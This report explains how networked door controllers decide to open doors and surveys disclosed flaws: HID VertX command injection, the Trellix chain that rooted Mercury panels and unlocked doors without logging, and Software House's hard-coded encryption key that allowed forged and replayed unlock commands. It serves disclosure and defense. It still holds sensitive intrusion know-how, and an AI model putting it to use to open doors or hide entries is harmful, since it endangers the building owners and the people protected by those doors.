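# Vulnerabilities in networked door controllers and access management software

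## How a networked door system decides to open a door

A physical access control system consists of the readers, controllers, locks and software that determine who may pass through a door, and when. Offices, airports, laboratories and data centers use these systems instead of metal keys, largely because an administrator can cancel a lost card at once, while a lost key may require a new lock. The controllers are small networked computers, and like other computers they have software flaws. Between 2016 and 2026, researchers and manufacturers disclosed serious flaws in products from HID, Software House, dormakaba and Ubiquiti. Some let a person with a network connection and no badge unlock doors or rewrite the stored permissions. Electronic doors also guard compute facilities, the data centers that train and run AI models, so these flaws can affect how well those buildings keep intruders out.

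### The parts of the system

*The Basics of Physical Access Control* (Brennan, 2024), an industry primer, describes the equipment at an ordinary door. A credential is whatever a person presents to get in, such as a card, key fob or phone. A reader on the wall reads the credential's data and sends it to the controller, or panel, a networked computer that usually serves a group of nearby doors. The controller checks the credential and works the lock through a relay, an electrically operated switch that supplies or cuts the lock's current. A sensor in the door frame detects whether the door is open, and a motion sensor or push bar on the inside signals that someone is leaving.

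The management server is the central software and its database. Administrators use it to enroll people and maintain the access list, the record of which credential may open which door and when. The server also configures the controllers and collects the event log, which records door openings, refusals and alarms. It may run in the building or in the cloud, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency on computers that control physical equipment.

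### One badge at a server-room door

Suppose a technician may enter a server room on weekdays between 08:00 and 18:00, and arrives on a Tuesday at 14:10.

The technician holds a card to the reader, which powers the card's chip and receives its data. *Hands-Free Lockpicking*, Stockenreitner and Schober's account of door-system research at the security firm SEC Consult, explains that in many systems this data is just a fixed identifying number. Other systems first run a challenge-response exchange, in which the card must prove that it holds a secret. The reader then sends the result to the controller as a string of ones and zeros. Entering a server room often requires more than a card. AWS's *Data Center Controls*, a public description of security at Amazon's cloud data centers, specifies multi-factor authentication for each person entering, so the technician might also have to enter a PIN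 or scan a fingerprint.

The controller looks up the card number in its own copy of the access list. It checks that the card is active and valid for this door, and that 14:10 on a Tuesday falls within the permitted hours. If so, its software switches the relay for a few seconds. Current flows to an electric strike, the part of the frame that holds the latch, and the technician pulls the door open. The relay responds to the controller's software, not to the card, so any other program or command that can reach the function that switches the relay will also open the door.

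Next the door sensor registers an opening and then a closing. Because the controller has just granted entry, it treats the opening as normal. Without a prior grant or exit request, the same signal would produce an event such as "Door Forced Open". A door that stays open too long can raise a separate alarm. AWS sends these alarms to 24-hour security operations centers. Its server-room doors also require a badge on the way out, and they sound an alarm if someone opens them to escape an emergency.

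Finally, the controller logs the time, door, card and outcome, and sends the entry to the management server. A line based on that entry, such as "Access Granted", appears on the operator's screen. The relay, sensor input and log entry all pass through the controller, so an intruder who controls it may be able to affect both the door and the evidence about it. Cameras can supply separate evidence, and AWS records the entrances to its server rooms.

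Designs differ on whether the server or the control panel decides to open the door. In NIST's example, the access control server approves the credential and the panel then unlocks the door. In *Physical Access Control Systems 101*, a US government guide for federal agencies, the control panel decides and sends the result to the server and the door. The difference matters because an intruder who wants to add a card has to alter whichever copy of the access list the system consults.

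### When the link to the server fails

People still need to get through doors when the network fails. *Card reader for security system*, a 1989 patent on Google Patents, describes an older approach in which a central controller made each decision. The reader used a stored list of people authorized to enter during outages only when it lost its link to the controller.

Many controllers now make all access decisions locally. HID says one of its VertX controllers handles all access decisions and event logging even when it cannot reach the central software. Software House sells a controller for up to eight doors whose local database can hold a million cardholders. In Microwaves & RF's *Redefining Access Control for the Smart Home* (2026), Jeremy Fromm of the controller maker Mercury Security explains that storing policies, credentials and events lets a controller keep enforcing rules during an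 outage, then fetch updates and upload its event history once the connection returns.

Fromm writes that this architecture eliminates single points of failure. That seems largely right for server outages, but a controller's local copy of the access list can become outdated. If the technician loses their job while a controller is cut off from the server, that controller keeps accepting their card even after the server deletes the permission. Local storage also creates more places where an intruder might read or alter the access list, since every controller holds some or all of it.

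Some functions stop when a controller loses its connection to the server. According to Keenfinity's *How to* page on lost server links, the controller in its ReadykeyPRO system runs from its own database but loses the central scheduler, guard tours and global anti-passback, which refuses a card a second entry until its holder has left. The controller can also run out of memory to store events. Software House's *iSTAR Ultra G2* controllers depend less on the server because groups of up to 16 communicate directly and can apply anti-passback within the group.

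The link between a controller and the small interface board that serves a door can also fail. Genetec's *About granting access through facility codes with offline Mercury SIO boards* (2025) describes a setting in which the cut-off board checks only a card's facility code, a number that many cards at one site share. This check could admit people whom the access list would exclude. If the installer has entered no facility codes or card formats, the doors lock, whatever state they were in before.

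In most of these designs, cutting the server link is a poor way to open a door. The main effect is that revocations do not reach the controller, and alarms do not reach the operator, until the link returns.

### Doors that open without a badge

A guard who recognizes a visitor on camera can unlock the door from a screen. The management server sends a command, and the controller switches the relay without checking the access list. Johnson Controls' *Software House* (2018) advisory describes a door module that takes manual unlock commands and database updates from a larger controller but can work alone during a network failure. Stockenreitner and Schober report that controllers in dormakaba's exos system also accept release commands and whole configurations from a central server. Remote release is normal and necessary, but it is safe only if the controller can verify which machine sent the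 command.

Controllers can also unlock doors on a timetable. Brennan's example is a "public access" setting that unlocks a building's entrance when business hours begin and locks it when they end. Anyone who can edit the timetable can therefore keep a door unlocked for hours without a card or further commands.

Fire alarms are a more complicated case. People often assume that an alarm unlocks every electronic door, but iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2026), a column on door hardware and building codes, shows that the US model codes are much narrower. On the most common kind of access-controlled door, the electrical system restricts entry only, and the inside handle always works. The 2024 codes do not require such a door to receive any fire alarm signal, unless it is a fire door whose latch the system could hold back; in that case the alarm must make the door latch. Other arrangements do have to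 release:

- Stairway doors that lock on the stair side must unlock there on a fire alarm, on a power failure or on a signal from the fire command center, so that people can leave the stair.
- Magnetic locks that a motion sensor releases must unlock on a fire alarm and stay unlocked until someone resets the alarm system.
- Delayed-exit doors, which normally hold a person back for 15 seconds or, with official approval, 30, must drop the delay when sprinklers or automatic fire detection activate.

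The stairway rule weakens security because it would let one tenant's staff onto another tenant's floor for as long as the release lasts, as the column's author acknowledged when a reader objected. Local codes may differ from the model codes.

The wiring determines whether a network intruder can interfere with the unlocking of doors during a fire alarm. Kisi's *Fire alarm control panels (FACP)* page recommends connecting the alarm to the power supply that feeds the locks, so that the alarm cuts the current directly, whatever the state of the controller or its network connection. Verkada's *Fire Alarm Control Panel* instructions also call for wiring the alarm's relay to the unit that powers the locks. Software in the controller cannot keep such a lock shut without power.

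That works because those locks need current to stay locked. A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, while a fail-secure lock stays locked. Both terms refer to entry from the outside, and most products of either type let people leave freely, according to iDigHardware's *FAQs about Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022). Fail-secure hardware is much more common where the lock controls only entry. Magnetic locks are typically fail-safe, according to *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH requires doors to its own high-value and hazardous areas to be fail-secure while still meeting the exit rules. In the example above, the electric strike would keep outsiders out of the server room during a power cut, but a magnetic lock would let them in once any backup supply ran out.

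### Four powers an intruder can gain

An intruder who reaches a controller or the management server may be able to open doors, change the access list, falsify the record, or deny entry to authorized people. Researchers have demonstrated most of this on real equipment. The web security company PortSwigger reported in 2022 that Sam Quinn and Steve Povolny of Trellix Threat Labs could remotely unlock and lock doors, subvert alarms and undermine logging on Mercury panels. For the same flaws, *Carrier LenelS2 HID Mercury access panels*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists altered relays and configuration files, unstable devices and denial of service. It also lists eavesdropping on the panel's communications, which doesn't open a door by itself but may give intruders information they need for further attacks.

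Opening a door means switching its relay, which takes effect immediately but usually briefly, so it is of little use to an intruder unless somebody is standing at the door. Changing the access list is slower, but the effect lasts longer. If an intruder adds a card or extends the hours of an existing one, the system will admit the cardholder as normal the following week and record an accurate "Access Granted" in the log. An operator watching for forced doors would see nothing wrong.

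An attacker can falsify the record by deleting events, inventing them or suppressing alarms. This lets nobody in, but it can hide an entry or cast suspicion on an innocent cardholder. An attacker can also deny entry by deleting permissions, crashing a controller or holding locks shut. On most doors people inside can still walk out, because the inside handle works mechanically, but the attack may keep out the guards or technicians who would respond to the intrusion.

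To enter a room, a person must be able to reach its door as well as open it. An intruder who can open the server-room door, for example, may still have to get past the lobby. *Access Control Synthesis for Physical Spaces* (Tsankov, Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2016) models a building as a graph in which each space is a node and each controlled door is an edge with its own local policy. A person can reach a space at a given time if it is connected to the street by a path of doors whose policies all admit that person.

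Changing one lock can also defeat a rule about a room elsewhere in the building. In one of the paper's examples, visitors may use a meeting room during the day but must pass through the lobby to get there. If the lock on a side entrance begins to admit visitors, they can bypass the lobby, even though the meeting room's own policy has not changed. Tsankov and colleagues were concerned with mistakes by the engineers who configure locks and did not study attacks, but the same reasoning applies to them. An intruder who compromises a single controller can open only the doors wired to it, while one who compromises the management server may be able to open every door in the graph.

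### Who makes, sells and runs the equipment

Panels are often sold under a brand other than their maker's. Mercury Security, which belongs to HID, builds controllers that other companies sell under their own brands or within their own systems. PortSwigger reported that Mercury has more than 20 of these original equipment manufacturer (OEM) partners. When the 2022 flaws became known, Carrier notified customers who had bought the panels through its LenelS2 brand, and Honeywell (2022) issued its own notice about the same flaws.

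A contractor, called the integrator, typically helps the owner choose the equipment, then installs and maintains it. Physical security staff then manage badges and watch alarms, while the IT department may run the network and the servers. *Physical Access Control Systems 101* tells federal agencies that the two groups must cooperate. Patches arrive slowly partly because a software fix may have to pass through the maker, the partner and the integrator before it reaches a door.

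The same guide contrasts standalone systems, which serve one site and typically stay off the organization's main network, with enterprise systems, which connect to that network and cover many sites. It favors enterprise systems for most agencies because one administrator can end a person's access everywhere and compare logs across sites. But the connection also gives an intruder on the office network a possible route to the doors. NIST makes the general point that this kind of equipment becomes less isolated as it adopts ordinary IT technology.

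### Terms used for flaws

A CVE number, such as CVE-2022-31481, is the public identifier of one disclosed flaw. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* page, the non-profit MITRE has maintained the scheme since 1999 with US government sponsorship, and MITRE and other authorized organizations, including software vendors, assign the numbers.

CVSS rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS is not a measure of risk. The base score in most advisories describes the flaw itself and does not account for where a particular owner has installed the device or what is behind the door. A controller with a 10.0 flaw on an isolated network may be in less danger than one with a 7.5 flaw that every office laptop can reach. A high score can also result from missing information, because NIST's analysts assume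 the worst case and assign 10.0 when a vendor withholds all details of a flaw.

An attacker can use an unauthenticated flaw without logging in or proving an identity. CISA gives the Mercury flaw CVE-2022-31481, which needs no login, a severity score of 10.0. It gives 8.8 to another Mercury flaw, CVE-2022-31486, which an attacker can use only after logging in. This second flaw is a command injection flaw, meaning that the device runs text supplied by an attacker as a system command.

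Many newer controllers run Linux, where the root account has full control over the device. Someone with root access to a controller can replace its programs and settings, which can give them all four powers over the doors wired to it.

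## Taking over the controller: HID VertX and HID Mercury

When a guard clicks "unlock" on a management screen, one door unlocks for a few seconds and the server records the action. An intruder with root on the controller can instead install a program that keeps running beside the manufacturer's software and switches the relays directly. The operator's screen may still show a locked door and no activity, because its readings come from the compromised controller.

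Full control of a controller means being able to run any program on it with root permissions. In Vice's *Vulnerabilities allowed researchers to remotely lock and unlock doors*, Sam Quinn of Trellix compared it to a "god mode state". According to GCVE (2022), an entry in a public database of flaws, an attacker who exploits one of the Mercury flaws can alter the panel's stored files and so keep access permanently, which means that restarting the panel would not remove the attacker.

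The controller is also a computer on a network. Quinn's colleague Steve Povolny told The Daily Swig, PortSwigger's news site, that root access to a Mercury panel would make it easier for an attacker to move to other systems.

In 2016, researchers found ways to take full control of HID's VertX and Edge controllers over the network, and in 2022 researchers did the same with HID's Mercury panels.

### A discovery service that ran commands

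A large building may have dozens of controllers, and the management server has to find each one. HID's VertX and Edge controllers ran a discovery service that let an existing access control system quickly find and add new controllers, according to Help Net Security's *Flaw in HID door controllers lets attackers unlock doors, deactivate alarms*. The server sent out a message and the controllers answered.

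The controllers responded to queries from anyone. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Can Remotely Unlock Doors via Flaw in HID Controllers* reports that a response contained the controller's hardware address, device type and firmware (the software stored on the device) version, along with details of the door, such as "North Exterior Door". These responses don't unlock doors, but they save an intruder a good deal of work. An intruder can use the door's name to choose which controller to target, and the firmware version suggests whether the owner has installed the latest fixes.

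The same service could change the blinking pattern of the controller's status light, presumably so that a technician could pick out one box among several. Ricky Lawshae, a researcher at Trend Micro, found that an outsider could use this function to take full control of the device. Zero Day Initiative's original advisory, *HID VertX/Edge discoveryd Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (ZDI-16-223, 2016), explains that the service did not check text from the sender before using it in a system call, a request to the operating system.

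This is command injection, and it works the same way in many products. When a program needs the operating system to do a small job, such as setting a light, it writes a command as a line of text. Part of the line is fixed, and part comes from whoever made the request. The program passes the whole line to the shell, the component of Linux that interprets typed commands. The shell cannot distinguish the programmer's text from the requester's, so if the requester's part contains a second command, the shell runs that too.

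An office clerk could make the same mistake with a form that reads "Please set the light to ____". A visitor writes "slow, and then unlock the storeroom", and the clerk does both. The clerk should have accepted only the few words that describe a light. Programmers can avoid the mistake by rejecting any value outside a short list, or by passing the value to the operating system in a form that it cannot interpret as a command.

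Two other design choices made the mistake much worse on the VertX and Edge controllers. The service required no login, so anyone who could send it a message could exploit the flaw. It also ran as root, so injected commands had full control over the device. If the service had run under an account with few permissions, the same error might have let an intruder control little more than the status light.

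The service also accepted broadcasts, which are messages addressed to every device on a network. Lawshae warned that an attacker could therefore use one to unlock every door on the network at once. A broadcast ordinarily reaches only the controllers on one local network, which may cover one floor or a whole campus.

### Why the server could not relock the door

Lawshae's most striking claim was that an attacker could leave a door permanently unlocked and prevent the remote management system from relocking it. The reports do not describe how, but the design of these systems makes the claim easy to understand.

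When an operator clicks "lock", the server can only send a request to software on the controller. An intruder with root access can stop that software, replace it or override its effect on the relay, so the request may arrive but have no effect. According to Lawshae in CIO's *Flaw in popular door controllers allow hackers to easily unlock secure doors*, complete control of a door controller includes all of its alarm and locking functions.

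Someone would then have to go to the door. Cutting the power would relock a fail-secure lock, but a magnetic lock would stay open, and guards would have to watch that entrance until a technician repaired or replaced the controller. If the intruder had opened many doors at once, the owner might not have enough guards to watch them all.

Trend Micro reported the flaw on 25 February 2016, HID fixed it, and the Zero Day Initiative published its advisory on 28 March. HID told SecurityWeek that the problem existed in older products and affected a small portion of its customers. Genetec makes software that manages these controllers, and its notice *HID VertX/Edge Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2016) gives separate patches for the "Legacy" and EVO lines. This suggests that the flaw was not confined to one old generation. HID gave no figures, so the number of affected doors is unknown.

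### How Trellix took over a Mercury panel

Quinn and Povolny studied the LNL-4420, a LenelS2-branded Mercury panel, in three phases. Trellix chose the panel because it was widely used in healthcare, education, transportation and government, and because it had security certifications.

The researchers began with the hardware, using debugging ports that manufacturers use during production to force the panel into states that bypassed its protections. This gave them root access to their own panel and a copy of its firmware. An intruder could do this step on any panel of the same model, without touching the one at the target building. The researchers had bought theirs on eBay.

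They then searched the firmware for programs that accept messages from the network, worked out the logic of those programs from the compiled code, and watched them run. In this phase they found eight flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

Because the panel was second-hand, the researchers did not know how old its firmware was and had no legitimate way to update it. According to Trellix's *A Door Isn’t a Door When It’s Ajar*, they tried several times to reach Convergint, a local contractor, before a sales manager responded. The company then built them a working demonstration system with a licensed copy of OnGuard, LenelS2's management software. When they used this system to update the panel, some of the flaws they had found disappeared. Mercury had already fixed four of the eight, but nobody had published those as CVEs, and the other four were new.

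In the last phase, the researchers attacked the panel over the network. They combined two of the flaws to gain root access remotely, then wrote a program that controlled the doors while the legitimate software kept running.

The table lists all eight flaws with CISA's severity scores. Mercury numbers the firmware of its LP and EP series separately.

| CVE | What the flaw allows | Login needed? | Affected firmware | Base score |
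|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-31481 | Buffer overflow in the firmware update process, which can run an attacker's code | No | Before 1.302 (LP) or 1.296 (EP) | 10.0 |
| CVE-2022-31479 | Command injection through the panel's network name | No | Before 1.302 (LP) or 1.296 (EP) | 9.6 |
| CVE-2022-31483 | Path traversal, which writes a file anywhere on the panel | Yes | 1.265 and earlier | 9.1 |
| CVE-2022-31486 | Command injection through a web function | Yes | Before 1.303 (LP) or 1.297 (EP) | 8.8 |
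| CVE-2022-31480 | Firmware upload that forces a restart | No | Before 1.302 (LP) or 1.296 (EP) | 7.5 |
| CVE-2022-31482 | Buffer overflow that causes denial of service | No | 1.265 and earlier | 7.5 |
| CVE-2022-31484 | Deletion of a user of the panel's web page | No | Before 1.29 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2022-31485 | Alteration of a note on the panel's home page | No | Before 1.29 | 5.3 |

An attacker can exploit six of the eight flaws without logging in. The most severe is a buffer overflow, which according to GCVE is in the process that receives firmware updates. A buffer overflow occurs when a program copies incoming data into memory without checking that it fits. The excess overwrites neighboring memory, which may crash the program or, if the attacker arranges the data carefully, make it run the attacker's instructions. In a path traversal, the attacker manipulates a file's name so that the device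 stores the file outside its intended folder.

Some of the entries are less alarming than they look. An attacker could use CVE-2022-31484 to delete user accounts for the panel's own web page, but not cardholders. GCVE warns that legitimate administrators could lose access to that page and might have to use a switch on the panel to get back in. For CVE-2022-31480, GCVE notes that the uploaded firmware must carry a valid signature. The panel checked the firmware's origin but not who sent it, so a stranger with a genuine file could force a restart.

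The Daily Swig identifies the two flaws in the chain as CVE-2022-31479 and CVE-2022-31481. The first let the researchers plant a command without logging in, but the panel would normally run that command only at startup, so they needed a way to restart the panel. Trellix describes the second flaw, which has the 10.0 score, simply as a forced reboot. This suggests that the demonstration used it only to restart the panel. Povolny thought an attacker could probably run code with that flaw alone, given some effort, but the researchers had no need to try.

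### What the researchers did to a real door

Convergint then built the researchers a full-size door on a movable frame, with the panel mounted above it, a card reader, and a request-to-exit device. Trellix says the door was wired like those in any building the contractor had worked on. For the final test, Quinn unlocked the door from home, a few hundred miles away.

Even with root access, the researchers' first program released the lock for only an instant, because the panel's own software switched the relay back almost at once. They had to revise the program to override that software. They also found the physical panel much harder to exploit than the emulated copy on which they had developed the attack.

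The program could unlock a door at will or keep it locked when somebody presented a valid badge. OnGuard's alarm window normally lists each badge that the panel accepts or refuses and warns of doors forced or held open. When the researchers opened the door through their program, the OnGuard server received no message.

Trellix concluded that an intruder could come and go "without any forensic evidence whatsoever". That is fair for the access control system's own records, but too strong for the building as a whole. A camera at the door would still have filmed the person, and a network monitor might have recorded the traffic to the panel. The planted program might also leave traces on the panel, although an owner would need a reason to look for them. The demonstration shows that an empty alarm list from a compromised panel is no evidence that the door stayed shut.

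The Trellix researchers also considered whether an attacker could lock people inside. They acknowledged that exterior doors must have an emergency exit that bypasses the lock, but argued that many interior doors open only with a badge. The US model codes described earlier make this less likely than Trellix implies, since the inside handle works mechanically on the most common kind of access-controlled door. An attacker could more plausibly keep guards or facilities staff out of an area, which Trellix also suggests.

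A skilled team tested one panel, using a network it had chosen and a door it owned. Povolny told The Daily Swig that an attacker must first have access to the panels' network, which he said could be difficult in some installations and trivial in others. In SecurityWeek's *Vulnerabilities in HID Mercury Access Controllers Allow Hackers to Unlock Doors*, Quinn adds that the panels should be behind a firewall and not open to the internet, though he doubts that every owner does this. The distance between Quinn's home and the door therefore proves little about how exposed a typical building is, and what the program could do once it was on the panel is stronger evidence.

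### One board under many brands

The flaws were in Mercury's firmware, and HID confirmed to Trellix that all of the more than 20 OEM partners using Mercury boards were vulnerable on certain hardware models. Five models were affected: the LP1501, LP1502, LP2500, LP4502 and EP4502. Mercury says it has sold over 5 million controllers to partners worldwide, but that figure covers all of its controllers, not just these five models.

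Those five models had many names. CISA's advisory lists nine affected panels, all from LenelS2. Honeywell's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in HID Mercury Intelligent Controllers* (2022) covers the same nine. On 16 June 2022, Genetec told its customers about the problem in *Critical vulnerabilities affecting HID Mercury controllers* (2022), which used Mercury's own model names. Keri Systems' *Notice Regarding Mercury Security Firmware Vulnerability* (2022) followed six days later. HID had posted new firmware for its partners, who would pass it on "based on their individual timelines", as it said in My TechDecisions' *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Popular Access Control Panels* (2022).

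An owner could easily have missed all this. The title of CISA's advisory names Carrier and LenelS2, and GCVE's entry for CVE-2022-31479 lists affected products from only two vendors, LenelS2 and HID Mercury. The owner of a Keri or Genetec system who searched those product lists by brand would have found nothing and might reasonably have concluded that the building was safe. An owner could also have wrongly assumed that every Keri controller was vulnerable, although Keri stressed that its NXTMSC controllers were unaffected. Because the brand is a poor guide, the owner has to know which board is inside the controller and which firmware it runs.

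Shared hardware has advantages. Mercury points out that its open design lets customers choose their software provider, and an owner who can change software without replacing every panel saves a lot of money. A single manufacturer can also fix a flaw once for every brand. If twenty companies each wrote their own firmware, they would probably make more mistakes in total, and some would have fewer people to find and correct them.

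The drawback is that a mistake in a shared board affects every brand that uses it. An attacker can buy one used panel, study it in private for as long as necessary, and apply the results to buildings whose owners believe they have different systems. Suppose a data center uses one brand at its outer doors and another at its server rooms, so that a flaw in one will not expose the other. If both brands contain the same Mercury board with the same firmware, a single flaw could open both layers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. Buying from two vendors does not prevent it unless someone checks that their products don't share the same board and firmware.

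### HID and Mercury advisories since 2022

No comparable set of published flaws in Mercury panels has followed. Radical Notion's *HID Mercury Vulnerabilities*, a page that compiles public records, lists eight CVEs for HID Mercury since 2022, the same number Trellix found. This is mildly reassuring at best, because four of the eight had already been fixed without a CVE when the researchers found them, and the public might never have learned of them otherwise. The page could also miss a flaw filed under a partner's brand, since its count depends on how each record names the vendor.

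Later advisories mostly concern the equipment around the controller:

- In June 2023, CISA described a flaw in the visitor management feature of HID SAFE, a software product, with a score of 7.3. Owners who did not use the feature were unaffected.
- In February 2024, CISA published a flaw in HID's card encoders and readers that could expose credential and administration keys while someone programs a configuration card. It scored 5.9 and required local access. A related notice from CISA warned that a person physically close to a configuration card, or in possession of it, could extract information from it.
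- In May 2024, Honeywell's *Vulnerabilities in LenelS2 NetBox* (2024) reported a hard-coded password, meaning a password built into the product, that allowed attackers to bypass authentication. The notice rated a second flaw critical. NetBox is a management platform, so an intruder there may be able to affect many controllers.
- In August 2026, Honeywell's *Copy Fail Vulnerability in LenelS2 NetBox Appliances* (2026) examined a Linux flaw that lets someone who can already run code on a machine gain greater permissions. Honeywell found no direct risk where users and integrators have no command-line access.

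Honeywell's reasoning in that last notice is sound as long as there is no other way to run code on the appliance. The Mercury chain shows that two flaws can each remove the limits on exploiting the other.

LenelS2 lists the Mercury X-Series as discontinued or retired as of March 2024. Mercury's newer MP controllers have secure boot, which checks at startup that the device's software is genuine. This should make it harder for an intruder to keep access after a restart by altering the startup files. Secure boot alone would not prevent command injection, because that attack exploits a flaw in the manufacturer's genuine software.

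Owners do not seem to feel better protected. *Mercury Security flags cybersecurity gap in access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a Mercury survey of 561 physical security and cybersecurity professionals. Of these, 32% said their current controllers lacked cybersecurity features, up from 21% a year earlier. Mercury sells the newer controllers, so it has an interest in the result. The increase may also reflect higher expectations rather than any change in the controllers.

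### What a score of 10.0 measures

The Zero Day Initiative gave the VertX flaw a score of 10, and the worst Mercury flaw received 10.0. CISA published the judgments behind the Mercury score. The attack works over a network, is simple, and requires no login or action by anyone else. It can cause a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning the attacker can read the device's data, change it and stop the device from working. The harm can also extend beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls a changed scope.

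CVSS version 3.1 converts each judgment into a fixed number. It combines these into two subtotals, one for how easy the flaw is to exploit and one for its impact. When the scope is changed, the formula is:

base score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

For CVE-2022-31481, the impact is about 6.05 and the exploitability about 3.89, which gives 10.7 before the cap. The command injection flaw, CVE-2022-31479, differs in only one rating, because CISA's entry lists the attack as requiring some action by a user. This lowers the exploitability to about 2.84 and the score to 9.6.

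That difference shows a weakness in scoring flaws separately. The action is probably required because the planted command doesn't run until a restart, but Trellix caused the restart with another flaw, without help from anyone at the building. The advisory scores each flaw but not the combination that opened the door.

These severity scores are approximate. Trellix lists CVE-2022-31479 at 9.0, while CISA lists it at 9.6. The choice of CVSS version can make a bigger difference. CISA scored CVE-2025-53697, a flaw in Software House's iSTAR controllers, at 6.7 under version 3.1 and 8.4 under version 4, which moves it from medium to high severity.

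Carrier, which owned the LenelS2 brand in 2022, disputed Trellix's scores. It told The Daily Swig that the scoring method was subjective and did not reflect operational risk in panels installed as the manufacturer recommends. The point about operational risk is correct, but it applies to CVSS in general rather than to Trellix's scoring in particular. Carrier itself filed the eight CVEs, and its record for CVE-2022-31479 gives a score of 9.6, which is higher than the one Trellix published.

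In CVSS, a changed scope means that the harm extends beyond the vulnerable component. The score does not depend on whether the panel controls a stationery cupboard or the only door between a lobby and a server room, how many doors it serves, whether a guard or camera watches them, or whether there is a second barrier behind them. Owners can adjust a score for their own circumstances, but the adjustments describe how important the device's confidentiality, integrity and availability are, and someone still has to work out what those mean for a door.

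The three Mercury flaws that scored 7.5 have quite different effects at a door, although under CVSS each counts only as a serious loss of availability. One forces a restart, one causes a denial of service, and one deletes an administrator's web account. Losing the account inconveniences the person who maintains the panel, and cardholders may never notice. A restart may briefly stop a panel from admitting anyone, which could matter a great deal if guards are trying to reach an intruder at that moment. In Trellix's demonstration, a restart also turned a planted command into full control.

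## Commands a controller accepts from the wrong machine

The attacks on VertX and Mercury controllers relied on programming mistakes in the handling of text, memory or files. Some door systems have a simpler weakness, in that the controller cannot distinguish the management server from any other computer. Its software can work as the programmers intended and still open the door for a stranger. David Tomaschik, a security engineer at Google, found this weakness in the doors of Google's campus in 2017. SEC Consult found an even simpler version in dormakaba's exos system, which European airport operators and energy providers use, and published its results in January 2026.

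### One unlock message

When a courier arrives at a loading bay, a guard clicks "unlock" and the management server sends the controller a message meaning "release door 12 once". An intruder with a laptop on the same network wants to open that door at three in the morning. To keep the intruder out, the message needs three protections: secrecy, so that outsiders cannot read it; proof of the sender, so that they cannot forge one; and freshness, so that they cannot reuse an old one.

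If the server sends a command as unprotected plain text, an intruder can read it, send it again at 03:00, or change a 12 in it to a 13.

Suppose the server encrypts the message with a secret key it shares with the controller. The intruder now sees only what look like random bytes, but can still notice that the loading bay opened just after they crossed the network at 17:02. If the intruder sends the same bytes at 03:00, the controller decrypts them to the same command and releases the door. This is a replay attack, and it works without the intruder learning the key or reading the message.

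Only someone with the encryption key can produce bytes that decrypt to a sensible command, so encryption can verify the sender only if no unauthorized machine has the key. If the manufacturer put the same key in every unit it sold, anyone who buys a unit and extracts the key can write valid commands for every other customer's doors.

To prove that it sent a message, the server adds an authentication tag, a short value it computes from the message and a key that only the server and this controller hold. The controller repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An intruder who alters a message cannot compute the new tag, but can still record an unaltered message with its tag and send both again.

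Numbering the commands solves that. The server computes the tag over the number and the command together:

tag = MAC(key, 4182 ‖ "release door 12 once")

MAC (message authentication code) is the function that produces the tag, and ‖ means the server joins the two pieces. The controller stores the highest number it has accepted. After 17:02 that number is 4182, so the controller rejects the copy sent at 03:00. If the intruder raises the number to 4183, the tag no longer matches. The controller has to keep its stored number through a power cut, because old recordings would work again if the count returned to zero.

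### The fixed key at Google

In *I'm the One Who Doesn't Knock*, the slides for a 2018 conference talk, Tomaschik describes how he noticed the problem. During a red-team exercise, an authorized attack on his own employer, he found network wiring in an area that contractors could enter. He traced the cables to the door equipment and recorded the traffic to study later.

Software House, a Johnson Controls company, made both the IP-ACM, a module that sat near each door, and the iSTAR Ultra controller it communicated with. Sophos News' *Knock, knock* (2018) explains that the module sent each badge number to the controller, which checked it and replied with an instruction to unlock the door or refuse entry. Manual unlock commands used the same link, so anyone who could forge messages on it could bypass the access list.

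In Tomaschik's recording, the first 36 bytes of every message were the same, although encrypted messages should look random from the first byte. Software House advertised AES-256 encryption for the product, and AES is a sound cipher. It works on blocks of 16 bytes, and in the mode Software House chose, the device mixes each block with the encrypted output of the previous one. Since no block comes before the first, the device mixes that one with a starting value that should be different and unpredictable for each message. The Software House devices used the same starting value every time, so two messages that began with the same text also began with the same encrypted bytes.

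That pattern suggested careless design, so Tomaschik looked for the key in the controller's firmware. He found one labeled "default" and noted that the programmer had not specified an alternative. When he decrypted the recording with it, the result looked more orderly, but he could not be certain he had the right key because the messages carried no authentication tag to check it against. He confirmed the key when he found real badge numbers in the decrypted text and matched some messages to doors unlocking.

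*Broken Cryptography in iStar Ultra & IP ACM by Software House* (Tomaschik, 2017) reported that an attacker on the devices' network could forge messages, replay whole messages, unlock doors and block legitimate attempts to unlock them. Sophos News reported that the devices sent their keys over the network, but in Tomaschik's account the key was in the firmware, so an intruder could get it without intercepting the target building's network traffic.

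Replay was harder than in the loading-bay example. The messages carried sequence numbers, and the module always opened the connection to the controller, so Tomaschik could not start a new one. In his demonstration, he placed a computer between the two devices and continued their numbering. The sequence numbers gave little protection, since anyone with the shared key could read the current number and write the next.

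Tomaschik also reported that an attacker could unlock a door without generating a log entry. Gizmodo's *A Google Engineer Discovered a Vulnerability Letting Him Take Control*, which summarizes a Forbes article about Google's campus in Sunnyvale, California, goes further and says the attack leaves no trace. Tomaschik's narrower claim is safer. A forged command bypasses the controller's own access decision, so the controller has no grant to record, but the door sensor would still register the opening and normally trigger a forced-door event. To prevent that event, the intruder would also have to withhold or alter the sensor's message, which a computer in the middle of the connection could probably do.

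Google told Forbes it had no evidence that anyone malicious had used the flaw, now CVE-2017-17704. Johnson Controls confirmed in 2018 that encryption was the module's only form of authentication. It said only the first-generation module was at fault, although Tomaschik had also named the iSTAR Ultra. If the company is right, owners can keep their controllers and replace only the modules. Replacement is the only complete fix because the original module has too little memory for its successor's protocol.

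### Why the web's remedy does not transfer easily

TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects ordinary websites, combines encryption, authentication and protection against replay. Tomaschik recommended it over anything a door manufacturer might design. TLS still has to verify who is at the other end of the connection, and the way it does this on the web depends on conditions that a door module rarely meets.

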